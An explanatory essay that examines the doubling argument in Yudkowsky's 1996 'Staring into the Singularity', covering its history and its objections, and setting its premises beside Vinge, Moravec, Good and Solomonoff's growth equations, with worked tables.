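# The finite-time doubling argument in Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" (1996)

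## The essay and the ideas it assumes

"Staring into the Singularity" is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, put on his personal web page in November 1996. The version read today opens with a short argument about computers. Computing speed doubles every two years. If the researchers behind that progress were programs running on the computers they improve, each doubling would make them work faster and bring the next one sooner, and speed would go to infinity within four years. Most of the essay is about what it would mean for minds smarter than ours to exist, but people tend to quote the doubling argument.

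Yudkowsky is best known now for arguing that such minds would probably kill everyone. In 1996 he wanted them as soon as possible.

### Yudkowsky and the Extropians

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced the essay on the Extropians' mailing list on 18 November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). He gives his date of birth as 11 September 1979 in a message headed *PS: Eliezer is only nineteen years-old!!* (1999), and he never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The Extropians were mostly libertarians and transhumanists, who hoped that technology would let humans overcome ageing and the limits of their brains. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom belonged to the group. People were already discussing the coming "singularity" when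 the essay appeared. Dan Clemmensen, for example, had finished a version of *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) that April.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky described how he came to write the essay. He had borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, from a library, and on page 47 he read Vinge's remark that once we create intelligences greater than our own, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew what he would do with the rest of his life. He wrote the essay a few months later. This account is consistent with his *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (1996), where he wrote that he first encountered the word "Singularity" in Vinge's postscript to a story reprinted in the same collection.

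The essay came out of Vinge's point about incomprehensible minds, and Yudkowsky's announcement of it keeps to that point. He promised to make clear how far beyond us a smarter being would be, and to supply an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He didn't mention doubling times there. He brought them up ten days later, in a letter introducing the idea to a stranger, and again two days after that, in a draft form letter for the public. He put the doubling argument first of fifteen items because it was the easiest to understand and an "attention-catcher". It seems fair to read it as a hook, which is a reason not to expect the care of a journal proof, though that doesn't affect whether the argument works.

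In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a list member writing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) asked how Yudkowsky could be sure that his picture of greater minds would extrapolate. Twirlip argued that a curve need not keep going, and that this one might level off at some universal point. Yudkowsky replied the same day, under the same heading, by quoting the essay's definition of smartness as what a mind finds obvious, either at once or in hindsight, and what it can invent and comprehend. They disagreed about how good minds could get, and neither mentioned the speed of chips.

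### Which text people are quoting

Yudkowsky kept revising the essay. A reader commenting on LessWrong's *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* reported that the earliest copy they could find already had changes from 2000, including links to the Singularity Institute. Another reader was puzzled that a 1996 essay mentioned the institute several times. Yudkowsky probably added those mentions later, since his strategy document *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he also kept revising, dates the institute's founding to July 2000.

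*Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001) is dated 27 May 2001. The programmer George Hotz recommended this version in 2023 as one of five links that shaped how he thinks. It opens by asking what happens to a two-year doubling when computer-based AIs do the research. The blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) copied out the essay's opening summary in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Her copy begins with the same question, so she very probably used this version or one close to it. It also includes the date 2021.

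A little of the 1996 wording survives because Yudkowsky pasted it into messages. It includes the definition of smartness and a set of epigraphs, which he quoted in another message about the form letter (1996). In one, Vinge recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected his story about an amplified human, saying that nobody could write it.

The doubling argument itself dates from 1996. Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote to a technologist whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology, and he posted the letter to the list as *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996). The letter contains the whole argument in brief, with different numbers: computers double in power every eighteen months, and three years after they match human researchers, computing power becomes infinite. He put the date at about 2025. Two days later, in the outline for the form letter, the doubling time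 was two years. From here on, the essay's wording comes from the later text as Papworth copied it, and anything from the 1996 messages is marked 1996.

### What Yudkowsky said about it afterwards

He first retreated from his arguments in the *Fortune* letter, where he called them "totally implausible". He considered them too optimistic, because bacteria in a dish also double but don't outweigh the world in four days, and also too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think.

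In September 1998, as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) began a two-week discussion of the Singularity with Vinge on the list, Yudkowsky wrote that he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. The mistakes he described concerned his hopes. He had felt sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, and had concluded that he would survive and become one of them. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but thought they could still take humans apart for spare atoms. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004), he counted his belief in their inevitable benevolence as an error too.

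Yudkowsky was less serious about the arithmetic. In a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published in March 2000, and that he reposted as *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), he said that he and others had "half-seriously speculated" that the function goes to infinity. He later declared on his website that everything he had written up to 2002 was "completely obsolete" and added that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law.

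That amounts to disowning the essay, but only the bacteria remark addresses the step from doubling to infinity. Mostly, his interest shifted. In *The Plan to Singularity* he already expected the breakthrough to come from a program that redesigns its own code, and he thought building one would take a great deal of original design work in addition to the hardware. He dropped the doubling argument without saying which premise fails.

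### Moore's law and the different things called speed

The first premise, that computing speed doubles every two years, is a loose version of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the most economical number of components to put on a chip had been doubling about once a year. A commenter on *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) pointed out that this means the same money buys more components, but a chip does not necessarily get cheaper. The law is now usually stated as the number of transistors on a chip doubling every eighteen months to two years. According to *Singularity draft review* (2005), a typical chip went from under a thousand transistors to hundreds of millions in forty years. That is roughly eighteen doublings, or one every little over two years.

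None of this mentions speed, and "speed" can mean more than one thing:

- **Transistor count** is the number of switches on a chip, and it is what Moore's law tracks.
- **The speed of a single processor** is how many steps it can carry out one after another in a second.
- **Total operations per second** adds up everything that all the processors do at the same time.

A machine with a thousand processors, each doing a billion steps a second, can do a trillion operations a second in total. But if a task has a billion steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the machine takes a full second to finish it, the same as a single processor would, and the other 999 sit idle.

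This matters because Yudkowsky's argument requires researchers who think faster. A machine with twice the total might instead run twice as many researchers at the old pace, and two people can't always do a two-year project in one year. In the *Fortune* letter he compared 10^17 operations a second for the brain with 10^12 for the computers of the day. Those are totals, and the brain reaches its total with very many slow neurons working at once. The difference was easy to ignore in 1996 because smaller transistors also switched faster, so all three quantities were rising together.

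### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The doubling time of a quantity is how long it takes to double. In exponential growth the doubling time is constant, which is the same as growing by a fixed percentage every year, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. An exponential curve can get extremely steep, but its value is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself. When the quantity doubles, so does that rate, and the next doubling takes half as long. If an exponential quantity and a hyperbolic one both start at 1 and reach 2 after 5 years, then after *t* years the exponential one equals 2^(t/5) and the hyperbolic one equals 10/(10 − t).

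| Size | Exponential growth reaches it in year | Hyperbolic growth reaches it in year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 8.75 |
| 16 | 20 | 9.375 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 9.99 |
| infinity | never | 10 |

For the first five years, exponential and hyperbolic growth would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. By year 10 the exponential quantity has reached 4, and the hyperbolic formula requires dividing by zero. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. In year 11 the formula gives −10, which suggests that it stopped describing anything real some time earlier.

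Yudkowsky remarked in the *Dr. Dobb's* letter that a hyperbola fits the history of world population much better than an exponential does, and that the fitted curve goes to infinity in 2029. Population can't become infinite, so the curve must stop fitting before then. A good fit to past data alone therefore can't establish that growth will continue to infinity.

### Outside time and subjective time

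Yudkowsky gets from the first kind of growth to the second by changing how he measures time. Outside time is ordinary clock time. Subjective time measures thinking by the number of years a human would need to do it, so a mind running twice as fast as a human has two subjective years in each outside year.

In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers gives an example of how much subjective time can differ from clock time. His laboratory builds a human-level AI at noon on a Friday, and everyone leaves to celebrate without switching off the computers. Kuipers estimates that electronics are six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. If the AI can use all of even the lowest speedup in that range, a factor of a million, it will have had nearly 7,900 subjective years by nine on Monday morning.

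For human researchers, two years of research take two calendar years, so the historical record of chip-making can't show whether computing speed doubles every two calendar years or every two years of research. The doubling argument works only if the second is true.

### Two meanings of "singularity", and Good's explosion

Vinge's Singularity is the point past which humans cannot predict events, because minds greater than ours are shaping them. He took the image from the centre of a black hole, where known physics breaks down. In the *Dr. Dobb's* letter Yudkowsky complained that people had run this together with graphs that go to infinity "on any grounds whatsoever", his example being the population curve. He sided with Vinge: the word properly meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the failure of our predictions that would follow. (There is also a weaker usage, which LessWrong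 associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which it means exponential progress in information technology. An exponential has no singularity in the mathematical sense.)

Vinge's Singularity could happen without a finite-time singularity. If a machine somewhat smarter than any human appeared and then never improved, our forecasts might well fail even though nothing went to infinity. Refuting Yudkowsky's arithmetic would therefore not refute Vinge's claim, and confirming that computers get faster does little to support it.

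Both draw on an older idea from the British statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design an even better one. He called the resulting chain of improvements an "intelligence explosion".

Good's idea concerns quality of thought, and Yudkowsky eventually made it his main subject. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he noted that people had written down several formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic or technological growth, but hardly anyone had tried to formalize Good's thesis. The 1996 doubling argument is closer to those formulas. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this type of argument a "speed explosion", in which faster computers make faster designers, who make faster computers. Yudkowsky's sum would be the same even if the programs never thought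 any better than one competent chip engineer.

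## The argument, step by step

The doubling argument doesn't depend on minds getting smarter. Yudkowsky had told the Extropians' list that "everything goes to infinity" because a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings. Robin Hanson objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each improvement takes longer than the last, and that nobody knew enough to rule this out. On 16 November 1996, two days before he announced the essay, Yudkowsky replied in the thread *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that extra smartness wasn't necessary. He wrote that computer power doubles every two years, restated this as every two subjective years, and concluded that it goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. He called this "recursive Moore's Law" and claimed that it would outrun any task, however its difficulty scales up.

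This only partly answers Hanson. Researchers with unlimited thinking time before a fixed date could finish any task that takes a finite amount of thought. But designing a faster chip might also get harder, and Yudkowsky simply assumed that it would always take two years of thought. Hanson could have made the same objection about getting faster that he made about getting smarter.

In Papworth's copy of the essay's opening, Yudkowsky uses three sentences for the step that he made in two on the list. Each sentence repeats the one before with a word or two added, and the argument depends on the added words.

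### Every two years

"Computing speed doubles every two years" is an observation about the past. Anyone can check it against a list of chip speeds and release dates, but it doesn't explain why speed doubles. Read literally, it implies that speed would double even if every chip engineer stopped working for two years.

That makes the trend a poor guide to what happens when programs replace the engineers, because we can't reliably extend a trend to new conditions unless we know what drives it. Papworth followed the passage with an old joke about extrapolation, in which the number of Elvis impersonators has grown from 170 when the singer died to 85,000 now, so by 2019 they will make up a third of the world's population.

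### Every two years of work

Yudkowsky then adds "of work", which turns a description of the trend into a claim about its cause. If research produces the doublings and all the engineers stop working for two years, the next doubling comes two years late.

To test this, we would need cases where the amount of research changed and little else did, and a smooth historical curve can't provide them. In September 1996, a contributor to the list approached the question through the labour market in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*. The contributor argued that companies would hire many more researchers if the doubling rate were very sensitive to their number, and would pay more for the cleverest if it were very sensitive to their intelligence. The contributor thought the big expense was the "grunge work" of trying ideas out, and that the size of the world computer market determined how much of this work was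 done.

I don't think this settles much, since companies stop hiring when the next engineer costs more than she brings in, whether or not their current engineers produce all the progress. Yudkowsky also needs the same researchers to think faster, which avoids many of the problems of coordinating a bigger team. But the grunge work is a real difficulty for his argument, because some of it is waiting for things to happen in a laboratory or a factory.

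In a longer passage, Yudkowsky explains why he reads the trend as a measure of work. He describes the historical doubling as the rate achieved by "constant, unenhanced minds", and estimates that at that rate computers reach human equivalence around 2035. He seems to reason that human brains haven't changed since computers were invented, so each calendar year has contributed one standard year of thought, and two of those years produce a doubling. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted the passage as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

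Damien Sullivan replied to Hanson the same day, disputing the word "constant". He pointed out that engineers already used programs to lay out and simulate chips before building them, so each chip helped them design a faster one. William Kitchen had made the same objection in November 1996 with a longer list that included hardware description languages, circuit simulators, thermal analysis tools and spreadsheets. He added that the number of designers had grown considerably over the previous few decades. So a year of chip research in 1996 involved much more research than a year in 1966, but produced about the same percentage improvement.

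Suppose, for example, that better tools and extra hiring together doubled the amount of research done per year every two years, and that chip speed also doubled every two years. Each doubling of chip speed would then take twice as much research as the one before. If a fixed group of programs took over the research, and their speed doubled with each new chip, they would work twice as fast on a task twice as large, so each doubling would still take two years. Growth would therefore remain exponential even with the feedback from chips to researchers. Kitchen predicted roughly this, a curve like the present one with a constant, though perhaps shorter, doubling time.

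In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky used a thought experiment about Intel to consider how strong the feedback from tools really was. Suppose Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or suppose someone gave them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed but none of the knowledge. He said he couldn't really answer because he didn't work at Intel, but he thought the old machines wouldn't slow progress to its 1998 level and the new ones wouldn't make it ten times faster. If he is right, Sullivan's loop was fairly weak and progress depended mainly on human thought, which helps the 1996 argument. But his answer is a guess, and it doesn't address Kitchen's point about the growing number of designers.

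### Every two subjective years of work

Yudkowsky uses the word "subjective" to specify that only the amount of thinking the researchers have done counts, not how much calendar time has passed.

Kitchen rejected the step but gave the clearest account of why someone might take it. At present, designers don't speed up when their chips do, and doubling chip speed takes them two years. If they sped up along with the chips, each doubling would still take two years of their experienced time, but less calendar time.

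To support this, we'd need evidence that a researcher who thinks twice as fast finishes in half the time. No human researcher has ever thought at twice the normal speed, so the nearest substitute is to measure how much of a development cycle is spent thinking. If a two-year cycle consists of eighteen months of thought and six months of waiting for a factory, doubling the speed of thought cuts it to fifteen months, whereas Yudkowsky's rule gives twelve. Even faster thinking could never cut the cycle below the six months of waiting.

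Hanson saw the gap immediately. He replied to the message of 16 November in two numbered sentences, saying that computer power does not equal smartness and that Yudkowsky would need "a bit more detailed argument" for the claim about subjective years. Kitchen answered the objection about smartness, correctly I think. The scenario starts with computers that are already about as intelligent as people, and after that only their speed has to increase. But he agreed with Hanson about subjective years. He thought that no natural law made chips double every two years, so there was even less reason to expect that figure to hold in subjective time.

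### The schedule

If we grant all three sentences, the rest follows by arithmetic. Two years after AIs reach human equivalence, their speed doubles. They now do two years of thinking in one, so the next doubling takes a year. Yudkowsky gives the next intervals as six months, three months and a month and a half, then writes an ellipsis and the word "Singularity". He estimates the date as 2021 and says he would personally like to do it sooner.

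The table continues his schedule a little further. Time runs from the moment of human equivalence, and speed is relative to a human researcher.

| Doubling | How long it takes | Outside time elapsed | Speed afterwards | Subjective years of work so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 16 | 8 |
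| 5 | 1.5 months | 3 years 10.5 months | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 4 years less 1.4 days | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | 1,048,576 | 40 |

The elapsed time gets closer and closer to four years without passing it, while the speed grows beyond any number you care to name.

On 30 November 1996, Hal Finney pointed out on the list that if everyone thinks and lives ten times as fast, progress may be ten times faster by the clock, but it's no faster for the people living through it, because only their time scale has changed. Applied to the right-hand column of the table, this means the AI researchers never see anything explosive. By their own count, their computers double in speed every two years, just as Intel's did, and can keep doing so indefinitely, because the four-year mark is infinitely far away. Only someone who stays at human speed would see a finite-time singularity.

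### What the argument assumes

Yudkowsky didn't set his assumptions out in a list. Written as premises, they come to something like this:

1. AIs exist that can do research as well and as fast as human researchers.
2. These AIs do the research that makes computers faster.
3. They run on the computers they design, and they move to each new generation as soon as the research for it is finished.
4. The pace of progress depends only on how much thinking the researchers do. Experiments, factories and funding never hold them up.
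5. Every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, namely two subjective years.
6. No physical or other limit ever stops the doubling.

Conclusion: within four years of human equivalence, computing speed exceeds every finite value.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them, and it matters a lot which one. Suppose speed has a limit, but the limit is a million times human speed. Speed then doubles on schedule twenty times and stops rising about two minutes before the four-year mark. It never becomes infinite, but nearly everything alarming about the argument remains. If instead each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the last, the doublings never speed up and continue at one every two years. So someone can think that speed can't become infinite and still worry about the argument, or accept that AIs will design chips and not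 worry about it.

The premise about moving to new computers covers their manufacture and installation. It also requires the AIs' own programs to run twice as fast on the new machines, which extra processors alone wouldn't achieve. In the passage Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky counts total computing power, multiplying one brain's operations per second by the number of humans. He switches between total power and speed without saying so.

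### What Yudkowsky would defend

Yudkowsky was more specific about the argument's faults in 1998 than in any of his later disavowals. In a reply to Hanson, he wrote that he had meant the passage to illustrate explosive growth and positive feedback, and had never offered it as a technical argument. He said recursive Moore's law wasn't plausible as an actual scenario, because nothing justified continuing the eighteen-month doubling forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities and doubling time of the humans they replaced. He thus gave up the assumptions that growth has no limits and that each doubling takes the same amount of subjective time, at least as something he could argue for.

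He still thought the scenario useful as what he called a "least-case argument". He explained that he had called it a "pessimistic projection" because it leaves out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence, all of which he expected to make actual progress faster. He argued that once technology can speed up the minds that make it, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and we can no longer use the human record to judge how fast things can move.

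Hanson replied that the passage might be only an illustration, but it was by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages. His complaint seems fair, because a minimum case has to be secure before anyone can add to it. Slow factories or rising research costs could make progress slower than the schedule, and listing the helpful factors it omits doesn't show that they would outweigh the unhelpful ones. Positive feedback doesn't show that progress would keep to the schedule either, because Sullivan's loop of chips designing chips already had positive feedback and had produced a steady doubling every couple of years.

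Later in the same message, Yudkowsky said he believed the Singularity would happen because he thought he could bring it about himself, not because of the doubling argument. With computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he expected to build an AI with more than human scientific ability within five years.

### The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion

In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (1998), Yudkowsky made a separate attempt at the part he had left out. Here the AI improves by rewriting its own program, while its hardware stays much the same in the short run. He describes this with three quantities: power (the computing power available to the AI), efficiency (how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power), and intelligence itself. A more intelligent program is better at optimizing its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore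 more intelligent again.

Whether the program keeps improving depends on the size of the steps. If each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller gain in efficiency than the one before, the steps can shrink until the program gets stuck, or "bottlenecked". If each gain leads to another at least as large, the program takes off. Yudkowsky thought the AI would probably get stuck somewhere below human level, break through, and then pass humans quickly, but he admitted that it might stop exactly at human level. The doubling argument could end only in infinity, but here he listed three opinions about how the process ends, without choosing between them: it goes on forever, it reaches infinity in a finite time, or it dies out far above human intelligence.

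David Chalmers, who named the speed explosion, separated these two lines of thought in a 2010 paper on the singularity. His version of the doubling argument, which is close to the premises above, is that if processing speed doubles every two years indefinitely and human-level AIs design the processors, the design cycle keeps getting shorter and soon reaches a limit point. He credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Chalmers also quotes the "subjective years" wording as Yudkowsky's succinct version of the argument, but he gives the essay's title as "Staring at the Singularity" instead of "Staring into the Singularity".

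A speed explosion requires that the designers run on the hardware they design and that each doubling take the same amount of subjective time. Good's intelligence explosion requires neither, and could happen on hardware that never gets faster, as long as each machine can design a better mind than its own. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent, but he thinks they work well together, since a new generation of machines might be both faster and somewhat more intelligent than the one that designed it.

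## What came from Vinge and Moravec, and what Solomonoff had already published

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Solomonoff. Yudkowsky credited Vernor Vinge as the source of his essay and didn't mention Solomonoff. Both accounts could be right, since Yudkowsky may have independently worked out what Solomonoff had already published. Vinge supplied the expectation of a runaway, and Hans Moravec had popularized a way of dating it, but neither had published the calculation that goes to infinity.

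### Vinge and the runaway

Vinge compared the coming of greater intelligences to a singularity in *Omni* magazine in 1983, and used the image again in *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), the collection that Yudkowsky borrowed. Yudkowsky's *Dr. Dobb's* letter quotes at length the passage on page 47, which describes a problem in writing fiction. Vinge "had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself going over an abyss, because the extrapolation led to characters more intelligent than their author.

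Vinge's idea is an odd starting point for a doubling schedule, because Vinge argued that extrapolation stops working once smarter-than-human minds exist, and Yudkowsky extrapolates chip speeds past that point. Limiting the schedule to hardware, and leaving open what the minds do with it, wouldn't remove the problem. Those minds design the hardware, so the schedule depends on how they behave.

In the same letter Yudkowsky credited the feedback to Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He wrote that its opening pages show enhanced minds getting better at enhancing intelligence, and that he and other readers then speculated about the function going to infinity. He certainly had the novel in mind at the time. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a few weeks after announcing the essay, he wrote of "Powers" and a "Transcend", the novel's words for superhuman beings and the region where they live.

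Vinge had also made the case outside fiction, in *What is the Singularity?* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Most people know it as *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that this progress would probably include making still more intelligent beings, in even less time. He compared this to evolution. Natural selection has to try things out in the world, but humans can imagine what would happen, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace us in the same way.

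Vinge calls the result an "exponential runaway", apparently using "exponential" in the everyday sense of very fast. He doesn't say how long any step takes or how much the steps shorten, so nobody can work out whether they all fit into a finite time. He commits to dates only for the start, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He mentions major changes happening within hours, but as something the novelist Greg Bear had imagined.

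Vinge also did not think speed was the important thing. He called a mind that merely thinks faster "weakly superhuman", and guessed that one running a million times faster than its captors would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would reach any human insight. He thought that many people's speculations relied on the weak kind of superhumanity, and that the strong kind, which involves more than speed, was a better guide to what would follow. Yudkowsky's doubling argument requires only the weak kind, though it starts with minds that, unlike the dog's, are already competent at designing chips.

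The paper also has a passage that counts against the argument. Vinge expects that if machines never became intelligent, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work needed for further improvements. On this view, each generation of chips takes more design work than the last, which William Kitchen's objection implied and Yudkowsky's assumption of a fixed two years of work rules out.

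Yudkowsky could have taken the idea of accelerating progress from the 1993 paper, but he cites the novel for it. He would not have found a two-year interval followed by a one-year interval in either work.

### Moravec and the date

The doubling schedule starts at human equivalence, so to date it Yudkowsky had to estimate when computers would reach that level. In the *Dr. Dobb's* letter, he described the usual method, which is to estimate the raw processing power that human intelligence requires and then extend Moore's law until computers reach it. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made this kind of estimate well known in *Mind Children* (1988). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had learned to imitate what it does.

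1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about a hundred calculations for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion calculations a second.
3. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and about 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise.
4. Multiplying gives 10 trillion, or 10^13, calculations a second for the whole brain.

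That was about a thousand times what the best supercomputers of the day could do, a gap of ten doublings, which would take twenty years at two years each. Moravec expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to reach the figure before 2010 and a thousand-dollar personal computer to reach it by 2030.

The first two steps compare programs and nerve cells that do roughly the same work, which most estimates of the brain's computing power don't do. The third step is much weaker, because Moravec's own two ratios differ by a factor of a hundred, or about thirteen years of Moore's law, and both assume that the rest of the brain gets as much computing out of its tissue as the retina does. Vinge reported that experts at a workshop in August 1992 disagreed about this. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within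 a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people supposed, in which case computers could fall short by a factor of ten billion.

Yudkowsky used Moravec's method but set human equivalence at 10^17 operations a second instead of Moravec's 10^13. Yudkowsky's *Fortune* letter starts from 10^12, and reaching 10^17 takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about twenty-five years at eighteen months each. Adding the three years he allowed for runaway growth gives 2024, close to the date he named. With Moravec's figure, the same calculation would have put human equivalence around 2001. The higher figure more likely came from counting connections: about 10^11 neurons, with several thousand connections each, signalling around a hundred times a second.

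Both doubling times that Yudkowsky used were in circulation. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom gives the doubling time as eighteen months and adds that it had been two years until about fifteen years earlier.

Yudkowsky doesn't name Moravec in the essay's opening or in the *Dr. Dobb's* letter, so he borrowed a method in general use, which he could have picked up in several places. Vinge cites Moravec for the hardware trend, and Yudkowsky recalled in 1998 that he grew up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book in which the science writer Ed Regis describes Moravec's ideas at some length.

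At the time, Moravec's own picture of the future had no shrinking intervals. In his 1995 article *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, he imagined robots evolving through four generations of about a decade each and surpassing humans in about fifty years. He did not publish equations that reach infinity at a finite date until 1999, too late for Yudkowsky to have used them in the essay.

### Solomonoff's two equations

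Ray Solomonoff spent most of his career studying how machines could learn general rules from examples, and he attended the 1956 Dartmouth College meeting that he considered the start of modern AI. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, a five-page paper in a management journal, Solomonoff (1985) described six future milestones. The first was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to fifty years. Later milestones included a machine with roughly human ability in a few fields, then enough machines to match the capacity of the computer science community, and finally a capacity many times that. He wrote his equations to estimate how long the last step would take.

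Solomonoff measured progress by the cost of a given amount of computing, which was halving about every four years. He assumed that computer scientists were responsible. If machines as capable as the whole community of human computer scientists joined in, there would be twice as much research and the cost would halve every two years. As computing got cheaper, people could buy more machines, which would do more research.

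To put this into mathematics, let *c* be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the amount spent on machines each year. Then:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows each year by as much as that year's money will buy. The left-hand side of the second is the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper, which Solomonoff makes proportional to the size of the community. The constant *A* must match the existing trend. With only humans at work, *c* stays at 1 and *x* should double in four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733.

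The two equations combine into one. The second is the same as dx/dt = Acx, and by the first, *x* equals (dc/dt)/R. Putting that in on the right gives dx/dt = (A/R) × c × dc/dt. Since c × dc/dt is the rate of change of c²/2, *x* must equal Ac²/2R plus a constant, and the constant has to make *x* equal 1 when *c* is 1. So x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R, and substituting this into the first equation gives Solomonoff's result:

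dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

At the start *c* is 1, the second term is zero, and the community grows only at the rate *R*. As *c* gets large, the squared term dominates and the percentage growth rate is close to Ac/2. Because that rate is proportional to *c*, the growth is hyperbolic. Solomonoff noted that *c* reaches infinity at a finite time for any positive *R*.

### How long it takes

The time the community takes to grow from one size to the next is the increase divided by the growth rate. Adding up all these times, from *c* = 1 to infinity, means integrating 1/(R + A(c² − 1)/2). If *R* is greater than A/2, the total is

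T = (2/Ak) × arctan k, where k = √(2R/A − 1)

and if *R* is smaller than that, a logarithm replaces the arctangent. The exact values are slightly shorter than those Solomonoff printed.

| Yearly spending, R | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Exact time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

His figures are all about a tenth of a year too long, probably because he used a computer to solve the equation in small steps. Steps of a hundredth of a year make the figures too long by about the same amount, because each step uses the growth rate at its start and so falls behind a curve that keeps getting steeper. The error doesn't affect anything else in the paper.

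An *R* of 1 means a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the entire human community. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long. With still smaller budgets, a project mostly has to wait for prices to fall. Each further tenfold cut adds about thirteen years, the time computing takes to become ten times cheaper if its price halves every four years.

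Solomonoff also gave an example in dollars. He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 of them, enough to match the computer scientists, would cost 100 billion. Repeated halving would bring that down to 100 million dollars by 2025, which he took as the starting point for the equation. Spending ten million dollars a year makes *R* 0.1, and the equation reaches infinity about eleven years later.

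| Years from the start | Size of the research community | Computing power per dollar | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 years |
| 8 | 3.8 | 13 | 1 year |
| 10 | 11.6 | 116 | 4 months |
| 10.88 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 11.00 | infinity | infinity | zero |

The project would have spent about 110 million dollars in all. That is implausibly little for an infinite research community, because *R* covers only the purchase of finished machines. Somebody else would have to pay for the factories and build new ones every couple of weeks towards the end.

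### Where he stopped believing it

Solomonoff didn't think anything would become infinite. He wrote that infinities of this kind in science usually indicate that the equations are ceasing to hold. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then circuits with many more components on each chip. He thought the technologies in sight could make computing cheaper by several more factors of ten. Beyond that, he said, we have only "a faith based on performance of the past".

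Solomonoff settled on the more modest conclusion that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He compared this to a century of inventions, from relativity to the large computer, arriving in a single year.

But a hundredfold increase is less certain than it sounds. In the table, the community reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity, when computing is about 8,700 times cheaper than at the start. That takes about thirteen halvings on top of the ten between 1985 and 2025, so prices have to fall by nearly seven factors of ten in total, and it's not obvious that "several" covers this. If the equation stopped holding a year earlier, the community would be only about twelve times its original size.

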